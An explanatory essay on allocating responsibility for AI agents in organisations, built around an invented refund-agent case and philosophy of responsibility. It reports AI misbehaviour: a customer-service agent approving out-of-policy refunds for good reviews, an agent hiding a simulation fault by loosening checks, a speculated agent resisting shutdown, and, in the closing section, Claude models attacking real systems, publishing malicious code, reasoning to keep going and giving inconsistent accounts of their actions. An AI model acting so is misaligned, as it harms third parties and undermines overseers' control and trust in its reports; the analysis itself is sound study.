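# Who is responsible when an AI system acts inside an organisation

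## The parties, and what it means to call one of them responsible

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers and handle routine office work. When an agent does damage inside a company, several parties could usually be responsible: the firm that trained the underlying model, the firm that built the agent, the company that put it to work, the employee told to watch it and, in some people's view, the agent itself. Calling one of them responsible can mean that they caused the damage, had the job of preventing it, owe an explanation, deserve blame or have to pay.

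### How an agent acts

Definitions of an agent differ in their details. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their surroundings with some autonomy, using tools as needed. It reserves "agentic AI" for larger systems in which several coordinated agents split up a complex goal and pursue it for long periods with little supervision.

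Faced with the same lack of consensus, a working group in Singapore singled out three features that matter for responsibility: autonomy, planning and action. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, convened the group, which had more than twenty members from government, universities, law firms and companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records their discussions. Autonomy is how far the system runs from instruction to outcome without a person stepping in. Planning means breaking a goal into smaller tasks, choosing among ways of doing them and changing course when one fails. Action is the power to change something in the world, and it separates an agent from a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on.

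That power comes from tools. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which by itself only produces text. The firm that builds the agent surrounds the model with ordinary software and gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request, for instance to look up an order. The software sends the request to the order database through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program makes requests of another. It then returns the result to the model, which produces the next request. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops the loop.

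Requests of this kind need credentials. A payment system accepts an instruction only if it arrives with a valid key or account, so somebody has to issue one to the agent and decide whether it allows the agent to read, change or delete records, or to pay out money. The payment system checks that the key is valid, but not whether the customer should receive the money. As IMDA points out, many agents combine a model whose choices are hard to predict with fixed rules on what the tools will accept, and the range of tools largely determines how much harm a malfunction can do.

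### The parties around one agent

In an invented case, an online retailer buys a refund agent from a software firm to settle delivery complaints faster. The firm built the agent on a language model that it licenses from a developer. Each night the agent reads the courier's tracking records for orders with delivery problems, classes parcels as lost or late, and refunds customers for the lost ones. The retailer's operations director has set a limit of £200 per refund, and the refund tool rejects anything larger. Under the retailer's policy, a parcel counts as lost only after ten days without movement. The software firm wrote that rule into the agent's instructions, but no software checks that the agent follows it. A service manager who works days supervises the agent and gets a summary of its refunds every morning.

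One night the courier marks a consignment of 500 coffee machines, priced at £190 each, as held at a depot. The agent classes all the parcels as lost and refunds every buyer. Each refund is under the £200 limit and nobody has set a limit on the total, so the retailer has wrongly paid out £95,000 by the time the manager opens the morning summary. The machines arrive two days later. When the retailer charges the buyers again, some have already spent the refund and go overdrawn.

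Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, citing a CNBC report, describes a similar real case that IBM found. A customer-service agent began approving refunds outside policy after such decisions brought in positive reviews. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports on a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, commissioned by the communications firm Sinch. Nearly two-thirds already had AI customer-service agents running, and about 74% had shut one down or rolled one back. Sinch has a commercial interest in the subject, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

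IMDA's group sorted the parties involved with an agent into seven kinds and wrote a working document on what each controls. The table applies those seven kinds to the refund case and adds the overseer, whom the group did not list separately.

| Party | In the refund case | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The firm that trained the language model | Training data and method, safety tests, stated limits on use | How others adapt the model and what they use it for |
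| Tool provider | The makers of the payment and tracking connections | The tool's code, access controls and rate limits | When the agent will call the tool |
| Platform provider | The host of the kit on which the software firm built the agent | Terms of use, the models and applications on offer | The finished agent and its uses |
| System provider | The software firm | Choice of tools, standing instructions, guardrails, features for human approval | How far the retailer relies on the agent, and the quality of the retailer's data |
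| Deployer | The retailer | The agent's permissions, extra guardrails, oversight procedures, use policies | Flaws in the system's design, outages of other firms' tools |
| End user | Service staff who pass cases to the agent | Their instructions, their reliance on its output, approvals at set points | Flaws in the system's design, outages |
| Overseer | The service manager | Whatever checks and stops the deployer has provided | The agent's design and, usually, its permissions |
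| Affected third party | The customers | Little beyond a complaint or a claim | Every decision above |

One firm can hold several of these roles. A retailer that built its own agent would be both system provider and deployer. Larger systems involve more parties. IMDA's working document also lists the providers and operators of orchestration software, which sets the order of the steps and assigns each one to a model or tool. The model developer and the system provider are together the agent's designers.

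The overseer is missing from the list because the group assigned the design of oversight procedures to the deployer, and monitoring and approval to the end user. In a real company, the person with "supervises the agent" in their job description may do neither. The service manager did not write the oversight procedure and does not give the agent its cases.

The group also listed ways each party might fail, and several of them fit the refund case. A tool provider may write authorisations that are broader than a task needs. A deployer may fail to test or monitor the agent periodically, and an end user may skip a review that company policy requires. Whether any of these failures makes a party responsible for the £95,000 depends on what "responsible" means.

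### Hart's sea captain

In the 1960s, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many meanings "responsible" can have. As captain, he is responsible for the safety of everyone on board. He drinks throughout the voyage and the ship sinks, so he is responsible for the loss in the sense that he caused it. He maintains that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors find him sane and therefore responsible for his actions. One court finds him criminally responsible for his negligence, and another holds him legally responsible for the loss of life and property. He is still alive and is morally responsible for the deaths.

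Karin Boxer reprints the story in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility* and labels each use of the word. Hart counted four senses: role, cause, liability (legal or moral) and capacity, which is the mental ability to understand and control what one does. He included the compliment "a responsible person", meaning someone who takes their duties seriously, under role, but Boxer thinks it is a separate sense. Only someone who has a duty can be irresponsible about it, so a parent who neglects a child is irresponsible, while a stranger to the family is just not responsible for the child.

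The storms were responsible in the sense that they helped to sink the ship, but nobody would hold them liable. Hart also noticed that when we say a living person *was* responsible for a loss, we report a cause, but when we say she *is* responsible for it, we hold her liable. This distinction applies fairly well to the refunds. An engineer could write in an incident report that the agent *was* responsible for the £95,000, and few colleagues would object, but writing that it *is* responsible would sound as if somebody expected the agent to pay.

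Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's scheme to AI and add the requirement to fill in every part of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be an AI system, an individual human or an institution. The occurrence may be a decision, action or omission by people or institutions, a consequence, or the output of an AI system. The paper marks an AI system's "decisions", "actions" and "omissions" with an asterisk to distinguish them from human ones.

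In the retailer's case, the exercise separates "the refunds" into at least four occurrences. The agent's 500 payments are actions, though only in a qualified sense. The software firm decided to leave the ten-day rule in the instructions, where nothing enforced it. The retailer's failure to limit the total was an omission. The £95,000 and the overdrafts are consequences. Someone may be responsible for one of these without being involved in the others.

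Porter and colleagues also restrict what each kind of actor can be responsible for. An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot have legal duties or liabilities because it is not a legal person. IMDA takes the same position on legal responsibility. Porter and colleagues add that an AI system cannot have moral duties or deserve blame, because it lacks something that moral agency requires. Philosophers variously identify this as sentience, consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act for reasons of one's own. Porter and colleagues adopt this as the standard view and acknowledge a few dissenters.

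Individual people can be responsible in every sense. Institutions can too, although Porter and colleagues hold that a company's moral responsibility reduces to that of its members, who can make choices and foresee their consequences. They take this view for consistency, because anyone who counts a company as a moral agent in its own right, although it has no mind of its own, will struggle to exclude software for lacking one.

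### Six senses, applied to the refunds

Hart's moral liability is too coarse for use inside an organisation, because the person who owes an explanation, the person who deserves blame and the person who reports to someone who can impose consequences are often different people. Separating these gives six senses of responsibility in all: causal responsibility, role responsibility, answerability, blameworthiness, accountability and liability.

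Causal responsibility means having brought an outcome about, with no judgement of fault. Porter and colleagues test for it with the NESS (Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set) condition. A factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough for the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. For the £95,000 loss, the set includes the courier's depot notice, the model's misclassification, the refund tool's acceptance of each payment, the missing limit on the total and a night with nobody watching. Removing any one of them would have reduced or prevented the loss. The test also works when either of two causes would have been enough without the other. If the retailer's own database had wrongly listed the same parcels as lost, and the agent would have paid on either record alone, neither record would have been necessary for the loss. Both would still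 count as causes, because each completes a sufficient set.

This sense includes the agent, the courier, both designers and the retailer, since it takes little to qualify. Porter and colleagues treat a causal link as necessary for blame and for liability (with complications where an employer is liable for an employee), but not sufficient for either. They mention NHS England guidance that advises people investigating patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. They sensibly object that investigators who cannot talk about causes will not find out how the harm came about.

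Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position, such as seeing that a type of harm does not occur. Hart used "role" loosely enough to include two friends on a mountain trip who agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps. He thought an order to a soldier to pick up one piece of litter was too slight to count, and his best guess was that "responsibility" fits duties that need care and attention over some time. In this sense, the service manager is responsible for supervising the agent, the operations director for setting its limits, and the software firm for building what it agreed to build. The agent has tasks but no role responsibility. A process chart may still list it as "responsible for refunds under £200", which is harmless as long as readers take the entry as a description of its work.

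Someone can hold a role, see the harm occur and still have done nothing wrong. Porter and colleagues criticise a UNESCO recommendation for blurring the distinction between having a role and being at fault, because it wants ethical responsibility and liability for AI-based decisions "always" to be attributable to AI actors according to their role. They also give four criteria for imposing a role fairly. Its terms should be clear, it should meet a real need, the holder should be able to carry it out in practice, and it should not conflict with the holder's other duties. Their example of an unfeasible demand is requiring a human to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds. The service manager's role is weak on clarity and feasibility. "Supervise the agent" might mean reading a summary or watching each payment go out, and a manager who works days cannot stop a payment at two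 in the morning.

To be answerable is to be open to a justified demand to explain and justify what happened. Answerability rests on what the legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008), calls basic responsibility, which is the ability to explain oneself as someone who acts for reasons. The explanation takes the form of a justification or an excuse. To justify an act is to claim that it was right, all things considered. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that it was not, but gives good reasons for having been confused, afraid or upset enough to do it.

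Suppose the board asks the operations director why there was no limit on the total. The director might try to justify this by saying that genuine losses come in batches, and that a limit would have kept hundreds of customers waiting for money the retailer owed them. Or the director might try to excuse it by saying that the software firm's demonstration was so confusing that anyone would have misunderstood what the limit did. In Gardner's view, people who can offer such reasons are responsible in the basic sense, even when the reasons are poor. By contrast, "I fainted at the keyboard" explains the event without giving anybody's reasons for it.

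The director therefore answers for the limits, the software firm's engineers for leaving the ten-day rule unenforced, and the manager for what they did with the morning summaries. The courier was one of the causes but does not have to justify an accurate depot notice to anyone. Gardner, following the philosopher J. R. Lucas, argues that theorists of responsibility focus too much on blame. He says that people who ask who was responsible often just want to find the person who can tell them why something happened. On the morning after the refunds, the retailer mostly needs to find whoever can explain them.

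A person is blameworthy if they deserve blame because they were at fault. Philosophers usually hold that this requires control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard notion of control as the ability to have done otherwise. The encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him. It may not excuse him if he caused the ignorance himself, for example by throwing away the operating booklet unread.

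Philosophers disagree about how the conditions fit together. Some regard knowledge as a component of control, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. Porter and colleagues are stricter than Gardner, because they apply both conditions before considering blame, when deciding whether a person is answerable for an outcome at all. For blame, they also require that the person fell short of a duty or a standard of care that others could reasonably expect.

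The manager was asleep that night, with no alert and no way to pause the payments, and so fails the control condition. The operations director could have set a limit on the total, so the director's responsibility depends on knowledge. Suppose the software firm's setup guide warned that a limit per refund does not cap the night's spending, and the director approved the settings without opening it. This case is like that of John's booklet. Now suppose instead that no guide mentioned the danger and that the agent had never misread a depot notice in testing. Some philosophers think a person must have foreseen harm of exactly the kind that occurred, and on that view the director is probably not responsible. Others require only a general belief that harm might follow, which is hard to deny for someone who has just given software the power to pay out money. If nobody meets both conditions, the refunds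 may leave a responsibility gap, a case in which harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but no one qualifies.

Accountability is a relation in which one party must give an account to another that can judge it and impose consequences. The term has a reputation for vagueness. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions, but it also identifies a common core of three phases. First, one party reports on its conduct. Next, the other questions the report and the first defends itself. Finally, the questioner reaches a judgement. The questioner may also impose a sanction or order a remedy, such as correcting the error, paying compensation or changing a procedure to prevent another failure.

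In the refund case this relation follows the lines of management and contract, which need not lead to whoever was at fault. The manager answers to the operations director, the director to the board, and the software firm to the retailer. The manager may have to account for the refunds because refunds are their department, convince the director that they did nothing wrong, and still be told to change the procedure. Many businesses record such arrangements in a RACI matrix, a chart of who is Responsible, Accountable, Consulted and Informed for each activity. Several people may be "responsible" for an activity, meaning that they do the work, but only one is "accountable". Porter and colleagues use "accountable" in a different sense, since their "moral accountability" covers blame, indignation and demands for apology, and so is closer to blameworthiness.

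Cranefield and Oren, drawing on work by Fox, describe accountability as soft when someone can demand answers but has no power to act on them. Hard accountability also requires someone who can impose a sanction or compensation. A customer who asks why the retailer charged them twice may get an honest explanation and still have only soft accountability.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. Only a human being or an organisation with legal personality can be liable, and liability does not always fall on the people who deserve blame. The retailer bears the £95,000 loss at first, because the money left its account. It may owe something to the customers who went overdrawn, and it may recover something from the software firm if the contract allows. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having done anything wrong itself, and strict liability requires no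 fault from anyone. An engineer who knew that nothing enforced the ten-day rule and told no one might also deserve a good deal of blame without having to pay anything.

### What there is to allocate

Long before the coffee machines reach the depot, somebody at the retailer or the software firm has to decide who will look after four things.

- Access rights are what the agent's credentials technically let it read, change or delete, which at the retailer includes drawing on the account that pays refunds.
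- Authority limits are what the organisation has decided the agent may do, whether or not a technical barrier enforces it; the £200 limit had a barrier and the ten-day rule had none.
- Monitoring is watching and recording what the agent does, so that people notice errors and can trace them.
- Recovery is stopping the agent, undoing what it did and repairing the harm to those affected, down to a customer's overdraft charge.

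## Whether an AI system can learn responsibility

It would be convenient if the refund agent could take over some of these jobs as it improved. After the coffee machines, the software firm will probably train it on more examples of depot notices. If it then works for six months without a mistake, somebody at the retailer may say that the agent has learned responsibility, as people say of teenagers and new employees. The argument that this phrase is misleading has three steps:

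1. To be responsible in the sense that accountability requires, a being must be able to answer for its conduct and must have something at stake.
2. Training and correction change how a system tends to behave, but they give it neither an ability to answer nor a stake.
3. So training produces conduct that meets a standard, and such conduct is not responsibility.

### Accountability asymmetry

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives an example that illustrates the idea that an AI system has nothing at stake. An agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer, and it can read the logs, change the settings and resubmit the job. If the run failed because the simulated physics is unstable, the agent could make it finish by loosening the convergence tolerance, which sets how closely successive results must agree before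 the software accepts them. It could also drop the diagnostic that reveals the instability. Either change would complete the task but hide the instability, which is what the scientists most need to know about.

A human scientist could take the same shortcut. But the scientist knows that the laboratory may find out and restrict what they can do in future, and this knowledge affects whether they take the shortcut.

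DeBardeleben describes the difference as two feedback loops. In the human loop, a person acts and an institution imposes a consequence, such as a reprimand or lost access to the machine, that changes the person's future. In the AI loop, an action leads to an evaluation, after which engineers adjust the model, its filters or its permissions. The agent has no career or professional standing to lose, so the people and organisations around it bear the serious consequences. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. The asymmetry does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or on people being more reliable than machines.

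DeBardeleben argues that predicting a consequence is different from bearing it, even though a capable agent may foresee trouble as well as the scientist does. An agent might correctly predict that a looser tolerance will hide a fault, and loosen it anyway because its deployment rewards finished runs. Better prediction makes an agent more competent and often safer, but if the objective is wrong, it also helps the agent find shortcuts whose problems appear late.

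All this concerns deterrence, which is only part of what makes people responsible. A refund clerk who leaves on Friday for a job abroad may have nothing to fear from a careless decision on Thursday, but still owes an explanation for it. DeBardeleben might well agree, since he thinks the question of whether a system can be blamed is a distraction in most deployments. His asymmetry explains why an organisation cannot rely on an agent's fear of consequences, but it leaves open whether the agent could be responsible in a way that does not depend on fear.

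### Answering with nothing to lose

On some theories, a person is responsible when it would be fair to blame them. Smith, in *On Being Responsible and Holding Responsible*, objects that these theories start from the person judging rather than the person being judged. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a professor whose AI agent is found to have been declining students' requests for supervision. The professor owes an explanation of the reasons behind the agenda they gave the agent, whether or not they deserve blame.

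On this view, the clerk with the new job is answerable, and having something at stake matters only for hard accountability, where someone can impose a sanction. The requirement to answer is harder to drop. If someone asked the agent why it refunded the coffee machines, it would produce a sentence about the depot notice, and it is not obvious whether that counts as answering.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) uses the example of a child who helps a bank robber to distinguish forms of responsibility. A child who doesn't intend to help is merely a cause. If the child means to help but thinks the robbery is a game, the action is attributable to the child. A child who can give reasons for helping is answerable, even without appreciating their moral significance. Accountability also requires appreciating that significance, so the paper looks to an AI agent's users and developers for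 accountability.

The refund agent can cite reasons, but philosophers disagree about whether it can act on them. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that it cannot. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then selects one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet thinks the output expresses no commitment, because nothing in the system takes that output as its own. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

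In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) takes the opposite view. She starts from functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, in a brain or in a computer. Developers train a model to predict text, but this does not settle how the model predicts well. She argues that current models already show weak reasons-responsiveness, meaning that in at least some alternative situation they would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. Her evidence includes how models weigh conflicting instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. She compares this to reviewing a friend's mediocre novel, for which no exact rule exists.

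Weak reasons-responsiveness is easy to satisfy. An agent that refunded every parcel except those delivered on a Tuesday would satisfy it. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who introduced the term, concluded in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that weak responsiveness was not enough for responsibility. They require an agent to recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, and to recognise some moral reasons among them.

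Keshet's case has a weakness too, because he describes training as text prediction and says that sampling plays no part in it. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own attempts at a task and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. His claim about commitment may still be right, but he cannot derive it from a description of training that omits reinforcement learning.

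Other philosophers require less of a moral agent than having reasons of its own. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides the field into accommodating views, on which a sufficiently complex functional organisation could make an AI system a moral agent, and sceptical views, on which current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness or moral understanding. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders give the best-known functional account in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. They consider it a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They even allow for censuring the system by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

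Floridi and Sanders would probably call a refund agent accountable if it adapts to new cases. By this they mean that the agent is the source of the good or evil, and they do not think that this makes it responsible. Their "accountability" is close to causal responsibility, so their account is compatible with the view that responsibility requires being able to answer for one's actions.

Christian List and Philip Pettit, writing about organisations, set three conditions for holding an agent responsible: it faces a choice that matters morally, it can judge the options in moral terms, and it controls which one it takes. They do not require the agent to have anything at stake. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) applies these conditions to AI. It accepts that current or future systems may be able to represent complex moral judgements, but argues that the theory begins to fail for such systems.

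The first step of the argument should therefore require less. Someone with nothing to lose can still be responsible, but they must be able to answer for what they did. An explanation produced on request counts as answering only if it gives the reasons on which the agent acted.

### Children learn from feedback too

Training an agent means changing its dispositions. Developers adjust the model's numerical weights until it predicts text well, then adjust them further by reinforcement learning. After release, the firm that built the agent can change its instructions or tools without changing the weights. None of these steps requires anyone to give the system a reason that it accepts.

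Being shaped by feedback does not rule out responsibility, because everyone who becomes responsible was shaped that way as a child. A two-year-old who hits another child gets a firm "no" long before understanding why, and some years later can apologise and mean it.

One response is that responsibility is nothing more than being open to such shaping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Moritz Schlick's 1930 view that asking who is responsible means asking whom to punish or reward so that punishment and reward achieve their purpose. Dogs, and perhaps AI agents, seem to qualify as responsible on this view. The agent in the refund case still may not be the responsible one, because talking to the operations director about a nightly limit could prevent more losses than retraining the agent would. R. Jay Wallace objected to a later theory of this type that blame is directed at the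 individual who did wrong, whereas a theory based on useful effects has to cover everyone the reaction might influence. Under such a theory, the right response in exceptional cases could be to blame someone known to be innocent.

Fischer and Ravizza better explain what the child gains. In their view, people become responsible partly by taking responsibility, which has three elements. The child comes to see that their choices affect the world. They accept that they are a fair target for reactions such as gratitude and resentment. And they base this view of themselves on evidence in an appropriate way, which for a child largely means growing up among people who react to what they do.

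A developer could easily train a model to write "I take full responsibility for this error". If the model wrote this because training rewarded it, regardless of the evidence about the system, that would not meet the third condition. The condition is useful here, but some philosophers think it excludes too many people, including some who consider themselves responsible and seem to be right.

Pettit and Victoria McGeer put more weight on the other people involved. Parents who leave a fifteen-year-old in charge of a younger brother may doubt that the teenager is up to it. But by treating the teenager as responsible, and making it clear that the teenager will have to explain anything that goes wrong, they provide a reason to live up to the expectation. Holding someone responsible can therefore help make them responsible. P. F. Strawson had noticed something similar in the raising of children,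 where rehearsals of holding a child responsible gradually become real.

If the service manager writes to the agent that "held at a depot" does not mean "lost", the agent will probably stop issuing those refunds for the rest of the session, so it is sensitive to criticism of a kind. It is doubtful whether this sensitivity is the kind McGeer has in mind. *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (2023) explains that McGeer asks only that a person be open to the influence of other people's reactions, "experienced as a form of moral address". Whether the agent experiences anything as moral address is part of what Keshet and Sekatskaya disagree about, and a change in its output cannot settle it.

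Learning from feedback does not by itself prevent an AI system from becoming responsible. In the convincing cases of learning responsibility this way, however, the learner is still the same person the next day and cares what others think of them.

### Memory, reputation and a stake in carrying on

The refund agent may not persist from one day to the next in a way that would let it learn responsibility. Many agents start each task with no record of the last one, apart from what the surrounding software supplies. Sekatskaya thinks the best candidate for a subject in current systems is the single running conversation, in which beliefs and intentions carry forward from one step to the next. If so, the subject that issued the 500 refunds had ended before the manager opened the morning summary, and any correction would go to a successor. She expects future agents to need a lasting memory and a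 stable character before they count as free agents.

Engineers can give an agent memory. The software firm could keep a file of past mistakes and load it each night, so that the agent acts on last month's corrections. An agent could also have a reputation, such as a public score that customers consult before they buy. But the software firm, not the agent, would lose sales if the score fell. DeBardeleben argues more generally that when an agent seems to persist, it is usually because of the infrastructure around it.

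Deterring an agent with the threat of a shutdown would require giving it a stake of its own, such as an interest in continuing to run. DeBardeleben accepts that this is possible in principle but thinks it could backfire. An agent with a strong interest in survival might resist being switched off or conceal its defects from the retailer. The threat would help only if the organisation could impose sanctions reliably without giving the agent new reasons to escape control.

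People hide mistakes to protect their jobs too, which is why many engineering firms hold "blameless" reviews. Cranefield and Oren also cite research suggesting that people who expect to have to explain their actions become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. Employers put up with these side effects because their staff already have lives and careers to protect. Somebody would first have to give an AI agent something to lose, and it is hard to see why a retailer would do that when it can lower the agent's refund limit instead.

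The case for giving an AI system a stake is stronger when there is no organisation, such as a retailer, to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) predicts that AI agents will commonly operate with no identifiable owner, so searching for a responsible person or company may be futile. The problem does not arise in this form inside an organisation, where an agent by definition has a deployer.

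### Responsible as a compliment

Hart's list also included the compliment "a responsible person". A responsible colleague double-checks an odd figure, asks when the instructions do not cover a case, and admits mistakes early. Much of this is competence that training may be able to supply. This is the strongest objection to the argument's last step, that conduct meeting a standard is entirely different from responsibility.

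*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral competence, the capacity to identify what matters morally and judge appropriately in context, from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. The paper gives reasons to doubt that current models have robust moral competence, one being that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and has no stable standpoint of its own. But this doubt is about how well models perform, which developers can work on. Floridi's more recent writing fits the distinction. In 2025 he described AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that a system can act on the world and adapt its behaviour towards a goal without understanding anything.

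The competence could include taking part in accountability. Cranefield and Oren want software agents that can account for their actions, demand the same of one another and improve as a result. In their invented example, a supply robot arrives hours late during an earthquake relief operation. The human operator asks why it did not take the direct route, and it replies that a rescue robot was in the way. The rescue robot confirms that it was on an urgent job. The operator then asks why the supply robot did not request a new aerial survey before it ran into an unmapped obstacle. The robot cites a rule that allows such requests only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator changes the limit to one hour for earthquakes, tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpones their maintenance so that they can.

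A few days later several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor traces the failures to the postponed maintenance and finds that the operator should have consulted a technician. The robots' answers were useful throughout because they were accurate and led to better rules. But the robots followed rules that somebody else had written, and in this story only the operator failed to do something they should have done.

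When the manager calls the refund agent "responsible", the manager is using the word in an extended sense, because the agent has tasks but no duties to take seriously. In this sense, a responsible agent is reliable, meaning that it gets the usual cases right, but it also handles unusual cases well, mainly by noticing that they are unusual.

### A guide dog, a trainee and a good record

A guide dog learns to lead its owner around obstacles and to refuse a command to cross when a car is coming. It has a stake in what happens, since it can get hurt and enjoys praise and food. Years of feedback have made its conduct dependable, and refusing a dangerous order looks very much like good judgement. If it still walks its owner into the road, nobody expects the dog to explain, and people ask the training school whether it passed the dog too early. Floridi and Sanders call search-and-rescue dogs moral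 agents because they save lives, but deny that the dogs are morally responsible for what, to them, is a game.

The refund agent can produce answers but has nothing to lose. Giving an AI system something to lose would not be enough to make it answerable, since the dog has something to lose but cannot answer, and nobody thinks it is answerable.

Suppose the retailer hires a trainee to handle refunds, with three months' probation and a £50 limit. In the second week the trainee reads "held at depot" as "lost" and refunds twelve customers. When the supervisor asks why, the trainee might say that nobody had explained the courier's terms. That is a decent excuse, because it moves part of the responsibility to whoever ran the training. The trainee was already a responsible adult on the first morning. During probation they learn the job, and the retailer finds out how well they do it. Probation also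 gives them a reason to be careful from the start, because they know that somebody will decide in the third month whether they stay.

If the retailer corrected the agent after the same mistake, the agent could then handle refunds equally well or better, since software does not get bored. The agent might also give the same excuse, and the excuse might be true. The retailer would value that excuse as evidence of a gap in the instructions, but would not owe the agent fairer treatment because of it.

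Organisations often treat agents like trainees, extending their permissions after a good record. Say the refund agent also starts with a limit of £50, and the operations director raises it to £200 after 1,000 refunds without an error. If each refund had the same independent chance of error *p*, the probability of 1,000 correct refunds would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. The record is therefore fair evidence that the true error rate is lower than that. At 0.3%, there would be one or two errors on average in a night of 500 refunds.

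The coffee machines led to 500 mistaken refunds because the refunds were not independent, and one misreading applied to every parcel in the consignment. The agent's record was evidence about ordinary nights and included few, if any, like that one. The record may also go out of date in a way a clerk's would not, because it describes a model that the developer may replace. The agent would then keep its name and the permissions granted on the old model's record.

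The prospect of a higher limit motivates the trainee, but for the agent the limit is a setting that someone else will change. DeBardeleben argues that trust in a system should depend on what it can alter and how hard the change is to undo. He also warns that authority can grow through a series of increases that each look reasonable, so people can see how much the system is now able to do only by reviewing the whole series. The director who raises the limit to £200 is judging evidence and is answerable for that judgement. The agent's good record can help to justify the judgement, but it does not make the agent answerable instead of the director.

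### What Anthropic attributed to its models

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was given a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. The models had been misinformed, and it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of the exercise. In August, a fourth incident emerged that the first search of the test records had missed, and by September Anthropic had revised its judgement. The misconfiguration was still the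 proximate cause, and the company believes that none of the incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments. The instructions also did not state which systems were in scope. But Anthropic now faulted the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and for recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

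The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers re-ran the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that they came from a real system.

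Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

These experiments are more informative about responsiveness to reasons than most of the philosophical argument. Opus 4.7 responded to a good reason once someone supplied it, but almost never looked for that reason itself. Mythos 5 passes the weak test because some evidence would have stopped it. It does badly on Fischer and Ravizza's stricter test because it discounted evidence that it could interpret correctly in other circumstances, which would make a person a strong candidate for blame.

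Mythos 5 was also poor at accounting for its own actions. Its replies to follow-up questions were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the reply. Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Medsker and Virmani (2026) similarly warn in *The accountability vacuum* that the system that caused a harm can also fabricate the explanation for it.

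The assessment also describes how Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5 that it had trained. The first had practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second had no such practice, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found it much more usable, and the safety tests of the time showed only a small difference between the two, so Anthropic chose the second. Anthropic found no definitive root cause of the biased reasoning, but it now regards leaving out the practice as a mistake that probably contributed to the model's conduct.

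A later experiment supports this. Researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it a broader set of such exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning in simulated tests fell from about 5.2 to about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The finished Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Training can evidently teach a model to give up when it should, which is a large part of what we mean when we praise a colleague as responsible.

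It is less clear how far the lesson carries over to real work. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which covers a separate incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behave better. The cause could be improved training or awareness of being evaluated. If it is awareness, the models would resemble an employee who has learned to be careful only when they suspect an inspection, which few managers would call responsibility.

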